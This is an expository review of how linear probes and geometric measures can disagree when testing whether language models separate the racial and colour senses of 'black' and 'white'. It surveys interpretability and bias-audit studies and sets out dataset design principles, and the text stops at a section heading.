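# Linear probe failure and geometric separation in language models' representations of race and colour

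## Probes, geometry and the two meanings of "black" and "white"

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal numbers to test what information they contain. For example, a probe might be trained to distinguish sentences in which "black" names a race from sentences in which it names a colour. Researchers can also measure the geometry of the same numbers without a classifier, such as the distance between the two groups of sentences or the overlap between the directions in which each group varies. The two methods can give different results. A probe may label only about 50% of new sentences correctly, no better than chance, while a geometric measure on the same numbers shows that the race and colour sentences are well separated.

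No published study appears to report exactly this pair of results for race and colour, but studies of similar cases have found parts of it. A drawing with eight points is enough to produce both results.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. These vectors have several hundred coordinates in small models and several thousand in larger ones. To study a whole sentence, researchers often average the activations of its tokens.

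*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the usual procedure. The researcher runs labelled sentences through the model, stores the activations from one layer, and trains a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from them. The model does not change. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation coordinates, adds a constant, and predicts "race" if the result is positive and "colour" if it is negative. Its boundary is a straight line in two dimensions and remains flat in higher dimensions. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can have a curved boundary, so it can fit more patterns, including accidental ones in the sample.

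Two common scores for a probe are accuracy and AUC (area under the curve). Accuracy is the share of sentences that the probe labels correctly, and guessing gives 50% when there are equally many sentences of each kind. AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly drawn race sentence a higher sum than a randomly drawn colour sentence. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and the score does not depend on the probe's cut-off. Both scores vary by chance in small samples. With fifty sentences of each kind, this variation typically moves an AUC by about 0.06 either way, so "near chance" here means indistinguishable from guessing at the sample size used.

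A probe with more weights than training sentences can classify almost any training set perfectly, whatever the labels mean, so only scores on held-out sentences, those not used in training, are informative. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, trained probes for race and gender on sets in which most sentences carried no evidence of the label. The probes reached an AUC close to 1 on their training sentences and about 0.7 on held-out ones.

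### Class means, spread and subspaces

The simplest geometric measure is the distance between the class means, which here are the average race activation and the average colour activation. That distance means little without the spread within each class. If two round clouds of dots have centres 4 cm apart and each has a spread of 1 cm in every direction, they barely overlap. With a spread of 8 cm, they overlap almost completely. Class separation is the distance divided by the spread, so it is 4 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. For bell-shaped clouds of equal shape, Hai and Li show that the best AUC any probe can reach is Φ(s/√2), where s is the class separation and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This gives a maximum AUC of 0.998 in the first case and 0.64 in the second.

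Class separation and linear probes are closely related. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a probe's weights as roughly proportional to the difference between class means. If the means are far apart relative to the spread within each class, a linear probe with enough data should find the difference. A probe that fails despite a large measured separation therefore suggests an error in one of the measurements.

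Measures based on subspaces do not depend on the probe in this way. A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through a common centre, and a class occupies a subspace if its activations vary mostly within it. For example, if four race sentences lie at 2, 1, −1 and −2 on the horizontal axis of a graph, and four colour sentences lie at the same positions on the vertical axis, the points form a cross.

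The race sentences vary along one line and the colour sentences along another, at 90 degrees to it. Subspace overlap runs from 0 for perpendicular sets of directions to 1 when one set contains the other. Here it is 0, so the two classes are as distinct as this measure allows. Yet both class means sit at the centre of the cross, so class separation is also 0. Whatever weights a linear probe uses, the race sentences receive sums in matching positive and negative pairs, and so do the colour sentences, which makes the AUC exactly 0.5. Logistic regression, the usual way to train such a probe, ends with every weight at zero. A vertical line at 0.5 does better on accuracy, classifying six of the eight points correctly and missing only the two on the left arm. A nonlinear rule that labels a point "race" whenever its horizontal coordinate is larger than its vertical one, ignoring signs, classifies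 all eight correctly.

### Three contrasts between race and colour

"Race and colour" can refer to three different comparisons, and a study has to say which one it makes.

| Contrast | What differs | Example sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sense contrast | The same word, used for race or for colour | "On the form she gave her race as black." / "On the form she gave her car's colour as black." |
| Group contrast | Text about Black people or about white people | "The next person in the queue was a Black man." / "The next person in the queue was a white man." |
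| Hue contrast | Text about black things or about white things | "The next thing in the van was a black chair." / "The next thing in the van was a white chair." |

The cross shows why a result for one contrast does not carry over to another. Suppose the right arm holds sentences about Black people, the left arm sentences about white people, the upper arm sentences about black things and the lower arm sentences about white things. A linear probe for the group contrast makes no mistakes using only the horizontal coordinate, and a probe for the hue contrast makes none using only the vertical coordinate. A probe for the sense contrast scores 0.5 on the same eight points. The reverse is also possible. If the horizontal line shrinks to one point and the vertical line to another, and the two points are apart, the sense contrast can be read perfectly but the other two can no longer be read.

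Published results need the same care. Hai and Li obtained an AUC of 1.000 for race in all six models they tested, using sentence pairs that differed only in markers such as "White person" and "Black person". These pairs contrast racial groups, but a probe could separate them by detecting which word occurred, without detecting anything about its meaning. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) reports 96.7% accuracy on colour classification from descriptions such as "dark green", but it studies hue and does not address race.

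The contrasts may still be related inside a model. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, trained probes to tell racial and ethnic groups apart, then looked for neurons whose output aligned with the probe's direction for Black people. One such neuron, in Qwen2.5-7B, raised the probability of "black", "Black" and a Chinese word for the colour black. This hints that the model uses some of the same components for the racial group and the colour. It doesn't show whether the model keeps the two senses of "black" apart, which a sense contrast would test.

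*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature definition and dataset. It gives the example of gender, which one study defined as the step from "king" to "queen" and another as the bias in sentences about nurses. These are not necessarily the same feature just because they share a name.

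### Present, readable and used

Three claims about a model and a label are easily confused. The first is that the activations contain information about the label, meaning that some rule, given enough data, could predict the label from them better than guessing. The second, narrower claim is that a linear readout can recover this information. The third is the causal claim that the model uses the information, meaning that changing it would change the output.

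A linear probe can fail to recover information that a model represents, depending on how researchers define the label. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) studied a small GPT-style model that had learned to produce legal moves in Othello, a board game with black and white discs. A nonlinear probe recovered the board position from the model's activations with high accuracy, but linear probes did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found the reason. At one of the later layers, the nonlinear probe classified 98.7% of squares correctly as black, white or empty, and the linear probe 74.8%. When they relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the standpoint of the player to move, a linear probe reached 99.6%. A black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so the direction that marks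 black reverses with every turn and largely cancels out over a game.

None of these scores shows that a model uses the information it represents. To test this, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to flip a disc, then checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the change to 0.10 with it. Hu and colleagues ran a similar test for race, using clinical sentences from which three models had inferred the wrong race. When they reversed the effect of neurons tied to explicit racial terms, each model's most common wrong answer disappeared, though the right one did not always replace it.

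A probe can also recover information that the model does not use. Belinkov describes experiments in which removing a property that probes had easily found did not always do much harm to the model's predictions. A failed linear probe is direct evidence only against linear readout, and only for the label, layer and sentences tested.

### Four possible outcomes

The probe and geometric results can combine in four ways. If the probe succeeds and the geometry separates the classes, the label, or something that accompanies it in these sentences, is linearly readable and accounts for much of the layout. If the probe succeeds but the geometry shows little separation, the label probably lies along a direction that accounts for little of the total variation. If the probe fails and the geometry shows no separation, the label may be absent, or too weak to detect with the sample or methods used. If the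 probe fails but the geometry separates the classes, either the classes differ in a way that no flat boundary captures, as in the cross, or one of the measurements is wrong.

Linear probes and geometric separation can agree and still mislead. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy at one layer of a language model, and the three sets of activations formed cleanly separated clusters. However, task format explained the whole effect, and interventions showed no link between the clusters and how the model reasoned.

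In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) use a simulation to show that a linear probe can succeed even when the variables it recovers explain little of the representation's geometry. They fed two hidden variables through a wide network with random, untrained weights. A linear probe recovered both almost perfectly, although they linearly explained only about a fifth of the variance in the network's output.

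Published examples of a failed probe combined with clear separation are harder to find, partly because of how people measure separation. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) reports probe accuracy and the average distance of activations from the probe's decision boundary, for language models that receive retrieved documents with a question. Its five comparisons show high accuracy with both large and small distances, but low accuracy only with small distances. These two measures are not independent, because both depend on the probe's boundary. An angle between subspaces is calculated without the probe, so it can more easily show separation where the probe fails.

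### What is at stake for auditors

Linear probes are a standard tool for checking language models for social bias, and researchers have often taken a low probe score as a sign that the model does not represent the concept being tested. Belinkov quotes earlier studies that explicitly did so. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, now lists this inference among the inappropriate uses of probing. An auditor who makes it could certify that a model does not represent race when the model does and its answers depend on it. Even a correct finding of absence would not show that the model is unbiased. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) links more biased word associations in Llama 3 to a failure to represent ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" as race.

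Hai and Li illustrate the difficulty with an imagined auditor who tests the same model for gender information on three datasets. The probe's AUC is 1.0 on matched pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". It is 0.70 on a realistic collection in which about seven sentences in ten mention no demographic attribute, and 0.55, which is within the range of chance, on a hundred sentences with still fewer markers. They advise reporting the last result as "underpowered", meaning the audit was too weak to detect the effect, rather than calling the model "unbiased".

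A chance-level score can mislead in large samples too. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a small network to classify the sentiment of tweets while preventing an opposing classifier from predicting the author's race, with dialect as a proxy. The opposing classifier's accuracy fell to 49.0%. They then trained a new, identical classifier on the finished network's vectors, and it reached 56.0% on 10,000 tweets, far above what guessing would produce in a sample that large. On tweets not used in the original training, it reached 59.7%. Both classifiers were small neural networks, so the first one's failure wasn't due to being limited to linear boundaries.

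## What studies have found about race and colour inside language models

Published research covers the three contrasts unevenly. Sun and colleagues come closest to testing the sense contrast, because they examined how a model interprets "black" and "white" where either the racial or the colour sense would fit. Five other studies deal with racial groups and one with colour terms. None of them reports near-chance accuracy for a race-versus-colour probe alongside geometrically well-separated representations.

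### Word associations before and after alignment

Sun and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3 models. The base version was trained only to predict text, while the aligned version was trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

The team wrote 9,232 prompts of two kinds, matched for length, wording and content. In an implicit prompt, the model has to assign "black" to one of two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and "white" to the other. In an explicit prompt, the model has to say whether it agrees with such a pairing. Other prompts used pleasant and unpleasant adjectives, or words for innocence and guilt. The bias score for implicit prompts is the share of answers that pair "black" with the negative word, so random answers would score 50%. For explicit prompts, it is the share of answers that endorse such a pairing, and an unbiased model would score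 close to zero.

In the 70-billion-parameter version, explicit bias fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.13% in the aligned one, while implicit bias rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

When names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake" replaced "black" and "white" in the prompts, the aligned model's implicit bias was only 38.5%. When the prompt began with an instruction to consider black and white purely as colours, the bias was 93.6%, almost the same as without the instruction. Sun and colleagues concluded that the aligned model treats the ambiguous words as colours and doesn't connect them with race, so training against racial stereotypes has no effect in these prompts.

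Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever produced it. But a model that pairs "black" with "grenade" after being told to think of colours may be drawing on associations with the colour. The 91.4% figure therefore measures a pattern in the answers, and a racial stereotype is only one possible cause of that pattern.

### Activation patching and the race-blind score

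Sun and colleagues used activation patching to look inside the model. Researchers save an activation while a model processes one prompt, then use it to replace another activation while the model processes a second prompt. Because nothing else changes, any difference in the output comes from the inserted activation.

The experiment used the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. The second prompt asked what the word "something" refers to and offered two answers, race or colour. The researchers recorded the probability of each answer. They then replaced the activation of "something" near the start of the model with the activation of "black" or "white" from one of the word-association prompts, and recorded the probabilities again. They repeated this with activations from every layer and averaged the changes.

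The race-blind score is the average change in the probability of "colour" minus the average change in the probability of "race". For example, if patching raises "colour" by 0.10 and lowers "race" by 0.09, the score is 0.19. The score is positive when the inserted activation favours "colour" and negative when it favours "race".

| Source of the activation | Aligned, implicit | Aligned, explicit | Base, implicit | Base, explicit |
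|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", sense left open | 0.188 | 0.005 | −0.022 | −0.051 |
| "Black" and "white", with the colour instruction | 0.189 | 0.096 | −0.022 | −0.030 |
| Names associated with a race | −0.345 | −0.334 | −0.038 | −0.042 |

In the aligned model, the score for ambiguous implicit prompts almost equals the score for explicit colour, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.944 across layers. Names give a strongly negative score, so the model can represent race and the method can detect it.

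Sun and colleagues also used SelfIE, a method that inserts an activation into a prompt asking the model to describe it in words. They sorted the descriptions of "black" and "white" into race, colour and meaningless text. The average number of race-related descriptions on implicit prompts was 96.44 for the base model and 24.75 for the aligned one. On explicit prompts, the averages were 129.64 and 51.89.

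### Making the model treat the words as race

If the aligned model is biased because it fails to represent race, making it do so should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues tested this in two ways on the aligned 8-billion-parameter model, whose implicit bias was initially 97.3%.

In the first intervention, the researchers took the activations of "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the implicit prompts, ten consecutive layers at a time. Average bias fell to 71.2%. Insertions in early layers reduced bias most, and those that began after layer 18 had little or no effect.

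The second was fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training. It used 431 examples in which an ambiguous sentence about "black" and "white" led to a statement about race. Bias fell by 54.9 percentage points, to 42.4%. The paper's introduction attributes the 54.9-point drop to injected activations, but those reduced bias by only 26.1 points.

Neither result isolates the effect of representing race. The insertion could have lowered the score from 97.3% just by disrupting the model, since random answers would score 50%. Inserting activations from an unrelated phrase would show how much of the fall came from disruption. The fine-tuning examples often described racial disparities, and the model's later answers explicitly mentioned racial perspectives, so the model learned more than a new sense of two words. After the researchers fine-tuned all the layers, the model failed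 to give a clear answer in 16.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% before. Fine-tuning only the early layers reduced implicit bias about as much and kept this figure at 3.7%.

The smaller model is also a poor substitute for the 70-billion-parameter model that showed the original pattern. The proposed explanation is that recognising race activates safeguards, which would account for the larger model's low explicit bias. But the smaller model had an explicit bias of 61.1%, so its safeguards were evidently weak even when the prompts asked about the stereotypes directly.

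### Does a colour readout mean that race is missing?

Sun and colleagues say the aligned model fails to represent race in ambiguous prompts, but their readouts support a narrower conclusion. Patching shows which of two answers an activation makes more likely. They did not train a linear probe, which would test whether a classifier can recover a label from the activation. An activation could make "colour" the more likely answer and still contain enough information about race for a probe to detect.

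The score is compatible with the aligned model still representing race. It is a difference between two changes, so a value of 0.19 could mean that "colour" rose by 0.25 and "race" rose by 0.06. Averaging over layers could also hide a few layers where race is prominent. The SelfIE results also suggest that the model still represents race, since race-related descriptions of its activations became less common but did not disappear.

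The base model scores −0.038 for names such as "DeShawn" and −0.022 for explicit instructions to think about colours, so the method barely distinguishes the two. Sun and colleagues take values near zero as a sign that the base model represents both senses equally, but the method may instead work badly on a model that has not been trained to answer questions. If so, part of the gap between the base and aligned models reflects how well each one handles the test question.

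These prompts also don't cleanly separate the two meanings. The ambiguous ones have no correct label, and the clearest examples of race use names, so the word changes along with the meaning. A direct test would train a probe on sentences where "black" clearly means either a race or a colour, then apply it to the ambiguous prompts. The existing evidence shows that, in one word-association task, the aligned model's activations for "black" and "white" favour the answer "colour", but not whether information about race is also present.

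### Probes that transfer from statements to names

The evidence on the group contrast is more direct. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained linear probes to identify the race, gender and class of a model's user. They wrote 2,500 messages in which users described themselves as Black or white, male or female, and rich or poor. Each message also mentioned another person with different attributes, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting a word such as "Black".

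The four models tested had between 1 billion and 24 billion parameters. At each model's best layer, the probes reached an AUC above 0.98 in the three larger models and above 0.92 in the smallest, OLMo2-1B. In OLMo2-1B, a small neural network did not do significantly better than a linear probe.

The researchers then applied the same probes to messages that gave only a surname. They took the 50 most common surnames among Black people and the 50 most common among white people in US census records, and wrote 25 messages for each. In Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, the race probe reached an AUC of 0.984. This is stronger evidence than a high score on the original messages, because the new messages contained no racial terms and the direction the probe had learned from explicit statements still responded to names. The labels came from census patterns, so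 the result concerns the model's associations with surnames and doesn't show that it can identify an individual's race.

Transfer to other cues was less consistent. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the probes' outputs with a survey in which Americans rated how strongly they associated various items with Black or white people. For GPT-OSS, the probe's ordering matched the survey's for all pairs of names but only 60% of pairs of foods. For OLMo2-1B, the orderings matched for 50% of pairs of vehicles, the rate expected from guessing.

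The race direction also influenced the models' answers. The researchers asked models to guess whether a user's parents came from France or Nigeria while adding the direction to the activations or subtracting it. As they increased the strength, the guesses moved steadily from one country to the other.

### Searching for a race subspace by its effects

A probe finds directions that predict a label, but those directions may not influence the model's decisions. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, looked for directions that do. They had two small models, Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct, make university admissions and hiring decisions from profiles that gave qualifications and a name suggestive of race.

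Their method, distributed alignment search, looks for a subspace that carries the effect of one variable, in this case the race suggested by the name. It works with pairs of applicants, a target and a source, who usually differ in both name and qualifications. For each pair:

1. The researchers run the model on both profiles and take the activations h_t (target) and h_s (source) from the same layer and token position.
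2. They replace the part of h_t that lies in a candidate subspace with the matching part of h_s. The new activation is h′ = P⊥h_t + Ph_s, where P keeps only the part of a vector inside the subspace and P⊥ keeps only the part outside it.
3. The model finishes processing the target's profile with h′ in place of h_t.
4. The researchers compare the result with the model's decision on a profile that combines the target's qualifications with the source's name.

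Training adjusts the subspace until the two decisions match as often as possible. For example, suppose the model would admit Scott, who has good grades, but would reject the same application under the name Deandre. The source profile belongs to an applicant named Deandre who has much weaker grades. The swap should produce the rejection that follows from the name Deandre, without transferring the weaker grades.

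Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new pairs for which the two decisions match. The researchers balanced the test pairs by outcome, so an ineffective swap should score about 50%. In Gemma, accuracy reached 85% for admissions and 84% for hiring, both at the last token of the prompt. At the end of the applicant's name, it was at most 66%. LLaMA's best result was lower, and the paper reports it as 72% in one place and 74% in another.

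Nguyen and Tan then replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with an average across races. This reduced the gap between Gemma's acceptance rates for different races by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring, on the paper's own measure. The same method reduced LLaMA's bias in admissions by about a third but increased it in hiring.

Gemma's subspace had 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, far more than a single "race direction". Interventions on that scale can disrupt a model in other ways. When the researchers removed 500 random dimensions instead, Gemma rejected every applicant. The search also favours any direction that helps reproduce the effect of changing a name, so the subspace may also include associations with gender or class.

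The subspace depended heavily on the task, although one learned from admissions also reduced bias in hiring. When the researchers presented the same admissions profiles as a bulleted list, swaps in the subspace worked no better than swaps in a random subspace. The same happened when the profile stated the applicant's race outright.

This last result does not necessarily contradict the transfer that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found, because their probes went in the opposite direction, from explicit statements to names. When Nguyen and Tan learned the subspace from stated races and applied it to names, it beat their baselines and reduced bias. The models and methods differ too much for a firm conclusion, but both sets of results fit the idea that stated race and race inferred from a name share only part of their representation.

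### Race-linked neurons and features

Hu and colleagues looked for race in individual neurons, using probes that classified statements about four racial and ethnic groups with about 75% accuracy. They searched the last four layers and kept only neurons that raised the probability of words clearly related to the relevant group. The neuron in Qwen2.5-7B that promotes both "Black" and a Chinese word for the colour black appeared again when they repeated the search with clinical notes that stated patients' race. A similar neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes "White", "white" and the Chinese character for white, so it is also unclear whether this neuron represents race or colour.

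The clinical experiment shows how race can be spread across components. The models had to infer a patient's race from sentences that mentioned only a language or country. Llama wrongly labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Reversing the neurons tied to explicit racial terms removed each model's most common wrong answer, but reversing those tied to indirect cues, such as countries, left some of those wrong answers in place. In Llama, the neurons for indirect Asian cues were more active than those for explicit terms but had less influence on the answer, so a neuron's activity did not reliably predict its effect. The Qwen and Mistral results are based on only 27 and 16 errors of the most common type, respectively.

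In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to two Gemma 2 models. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, here about 16,000, in the hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. The models processed hospital discharge summaries for patients who had reported their race as Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned the patient's race.

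In both models, the feature that best predicted race responded to terms such as "African American". Used alone, it predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. It also responded to mentions of cocaine use, imprisonment and gunshot wounds, so some of its predictive power may come from stereotypes or real differences in the notes rather than from mentions of race.

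Increasing this feature made the models much more likely to predict that a patient would become "belligerent". The share of positive answers rose by 0.51 in the smaller model and 0.80 in the larger. When the smaller model invented patients with a history of cocaine abuse, removing the feature reduced the share who were Black from 88% to 46%. But in more realistic tasks based on patient notes and clinical cases, removing all the race-related features the researchers had identified changed the models' preference between "yes" and "no" by no more than 3%.

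Ahsan and Wallace report in the appendix that they could not find a feature in the middle layers that responded only to "white" as a race. The features they found responded to any use of the word, including "white blood cell". The middle layers may not separate the two senses of "white", but the result may also reflect how the SAE divides the activations. A linear probe can combine many features, so it might distinguish the senses even if no single feature does. The comparison with the "Black" feature is also uneven, because "African American" doesn't have the ambiguity of "white".

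### Small differences and large interventions

The difference between racial groups can be very small compared with the whole activation. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3-12B-IT 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or white. The approval rates were almost identical, at 27.13% and 27.27%.

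For each layer, the researchers subtracted the activation for the white-associated name from the activation for the Black-associated name, then averaged the results over all pairs. The length of this average difference grew from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. The researchers compared it with the size of the full activations in two layers, including the one where it peaked, and it was only about 1% as large in both. The cosine similarity between paired activations, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, stayed close to 1 in almost every layer.

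Neither figure shows whether a probe could tell the groups apart, because that depends on how much activations vary within each group, not on their overall size. A difference of 1% can separate two groups completely if activations within each group vary even less in that direction, but if they vary much more, the groups overlap.

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of it to the activations. When they added 40 times the difference at layers 18 to 24, the model denied nearly all of the 32 applications under white-associated names that it had previously approved. The reverse intervention, on denied applications under Black-associated names, produced few approvals. In Qwen2.5-14B, by contrast, the effects were strongest on applications under Black-associated names. Llama-3.1-8B stopped giving coherent answers before its decisions changed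 reliably.

These interventions were much larger than the differences that occur naturally. If the average difference is 1% of an activation's size, adding it 40 times changes the activation by about 40%. As a check, the researchers repeated the procedure using differences between names associated with the same race. This changed far fewer decisions, but those vectors were also shorter, so the same multiplier produced a smaller change in the activations. Comparing vectors of equal length would show how much of the effect depends on direction.

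The difference vector from layer 46 changed decisions more effectively at layer 24 than layer 24's own difference vector did. The researchers take this as evidence that later layers amplify information about race that is relevant to the decision. But the vector from layer 46 is longer, so here too length could explain at least part of the greater effect.

Tripathy and Buckmann found no race-related features when they used SAEs on Gemma 3, whereas Ahsan and Wallace found some in Gemma 2. The applications in Tripathy and Buckmann's study contained only names, while some of the hospital notes in Ahsan and Wallace's study stated the patient's race. Together, these results suggest that the features SAEs find depend on how the text expresses race, though the models and SAEs also differed.

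### The geometry of colour terms

Loyola and colleagues studied colour in six language models, five trained only on text and one on both text and images. They used 8,521 plain colour descriptions, such as "dark green", in ten languages, 21,364 more inventive names, such as "garden's darkest night", in six languages, and 122 standard colour samples. Every item had coordinates in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance approximates how different two colours look to people.

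The main measure was centred kernel alignment, which compares two patterns of similarity. The researchers calculated how similar every pair of descriptions was in the model's activations, then how similar the corresponding colours were in CIE–LAB. The score is near 1 when the two patterns agree closely and near 0 when they have little in common.

Agreement with human colour perception was weak. In samples of 122 English descriptions, the text-only models' average scores peaked at between 0.20 and 0.26, usually in one of the first few layers, and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the final layer. Descriptions that contained a basic colour term, such as "red", had peak scores three to four times as high as those without one.

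Agreement between languages was stronger. When the researchers compared descriptions of the same colours in different languages, the models scored between 0.56 and 0.71 at the input and between 0.29 and 0.56 at the final layer. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a structure based on how people write about colours, which only partly follows how colours look. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because the team's checks showed that scores can rise when a comparison uses fewer descriptions.

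Linear probes distinguished warm colours from cool ones well, despite the low alignment scores. The 96.7% result mentioned earlier came from layer 6 of Mistral-7B. Llama-3.1-8B reached 95.0% and Qwen2.5-7B 90.8%, also in early layers. A probe can succeed when the alignment score is low because it requires only one direction that separates warm from cool, while the alignment score depends on the similarities between all pairs of colours.

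Loyola and colleagues also argue that layers with better alignment give better probe results. In one case, the correlation between alignment and accuracy across Llama's layers was 0.70. However, only 15 of the 120 correlations they calculated using four geometric measures (12.5%) were statistically significant, compared with about six expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Geometry was therefore linked to probe accuracy in some cases, but the link was unreliable overall, even for a property as easy to define as colour.

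## Choosing the contrast, the sentences and the labels

A direct test of the sense contrast needs a purpose-built data set in which every sentence contains "black" or "white", the context makes clear whether the word names a race or a colour, and nothing else differs systematically between the race sentences and the colour sentences. Small departures from these conditions can cause a probe to score highly when the activations contain no information about the word's sense, or near chance when they do.

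### Crossing the word with the sense

In sentences collected from the web, "black" might appear in 80% of the race sentences and only 20% of the colour sentences. A probe that detected only the word would then score 80%. A crossed design prevents this by using each word equally often in each sense.

| | Race | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| "black" | "The form asked about her ancestry, so she wrote black." | "The form asked about her bicycle, so she wrote black." |
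| "white" | "The form asked about her ancestry, so she wrote white." | "The form asked about her bicycle, so she wrote white." |

In these four sentences, knowing which word appears does not help identify its sense. *Perturbation* (2026), which tested a method for tracing what language models represent, applied part of the same principle to 20 ambiguous words. It used 100 sentences for each word, divided equally among the word's senses.

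Crossing also allows a stricter test, in which researchers train the probe on the "black" sentences and score it on the "white" ones. If the probe passes, it is using something the two words share. Researchers should also report the score for each word separately. If the direction that marks race for "black" marks colour for "white", a linear probe trained on both words scores 50%, even though a separate probe for each word would make no mistakes. Linear probes had a similar problem with the black and white discs in the Othello model.

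Capitalisation can also reveal which sense is meant. Many American publications capitalise "Black" as a race but not as a colour, so a probe can succeed on a data set that follows this convention just by detecting the capital letter. Using lower case throughout removes this clue but makes some race sentences slightly less typical.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, measured how badly an uncrossed design can mislead. The paper tested whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct represents the difference between a test question and an ordinary user's request. Test questions tend to have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, which users' requests usually lack. A probe trained on that contrast scored almost perfectly on similar examples. But when another model rewrote the users' requests in a test format, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as test questions. It also missed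 every conversational item that served as an informal test question.

When the training set included all four combinations of purpose and format, the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%, and the probe correctly classified every conversational test item. Format therefore no longer determined the probe's output. However, the probe could still have relied on differences between collections rather than on the purpose of the text, because all the requests came from one collection of conversations and all the test items came from others.

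### Placing the cue and matching the length

Most current language models process text from left to right. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) describes the mask that lets each token draw only on earlier positions. If the probe uses the activation at "black" or "white", the words that show whether it refers to race or colour must therefore come before it.

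*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) includes an example that would fail this requirement. The sentences "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" are identical up to and including "bank", so a left-to-right model computes the same activation for "bank" in both, at every layer. A probe on that word could do no better than chance, and the distance between the two activations would be zero, even if the model distinguished the senses perfectly a few words later.

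Researchers could instead use the last token or average over the sentence, which brings later words into the measurement. But the average then includes the activations of "money" and "fishing" themselves, so a probe can succeed even if the model represents "bank" the same way in both contexts. Putting the cue first and the target word last, as in the table, avoids this problem because researchers can measure the cue's effect at the target word itself.

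The target word should also have the same position in both sentences, because position affects activations. Its position can differ even when the sentences have the same number of words, since a model may split "ancestry" into more tokens than "bicycle", so researchers need to check this separately for each model. Scott and colleagues started with 190 candidate pairs for words with unrelated meanings. When they required identical tokenisation and positions, and clearly different predictions for the next word, only 66 to 86 pairs per model remained. They had kept 156 to 167 without the positional requirement and with a looser one on predictions.

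Their filter on predictions suited a study of how models resolve ambiguity, but it would bias a probing study because it removes pairs for which the model's output barely changes. Those pairs are the most likely to reveal that a model does not separate the senses.

Sentences taken from real text rarely match this closely, but researchers can still equalise the distribution of lengths. Devbunova's test questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the users' requests. Devbunova divided the test questions into 30 length bands and drew the same number of requests from each band, which gave 1,076 examples of each kind with similar lengths.

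The order of words in a prompt can also matter. Sun and colleagues made four versions of each word-association prompt and randomised the order of the words, so that "black" was not always the first option. A sense data set that mentions both words in one sentence needs their order randomised too.

### Sentences with no single correct sense

"The artist painted a black figure" could describe the figure's race or its colour. The sentence doesn't give enough context to tell which, so more careful labelling will not help. Researchers should leave such sentences out of the data used to train and score the probe, though they can still apply the trained probe to them.

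If the ambiguous sentences have to count towards the score, one option is to ask several readers and record the share who choose race. This share, called a soft label, also limits how accurate any probe can be. If 70% of readers would choose race for a sentence, a probe can agree with a randomly chosen reader at most 70% of the time, by always answering "race". Averaging these limits over all sentences gives the highest accuracy any probe could reach. A score of 60% is poor if the limit is 95% but close to the best possible if the limit is 62%.

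Small panels make the limit look too high. Suppose readers are equally likely to give a sentence either of two labels, so the true limit is 50%. Three readers will all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the apparent limit averages 75%. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) analyses how to estimate the best possible AUC from soft labels, including those made by averaging several readers' imperfect answers.

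Readers can also rate how closely two uses of a word are related, instead of choosing a sense. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how small language models learn to handle ambiguous words, used such ratings. They suit "black" and "white" because the racial sense grew out of the colour sense and some uses draw on both.

### How wrong labels lower a probe's score

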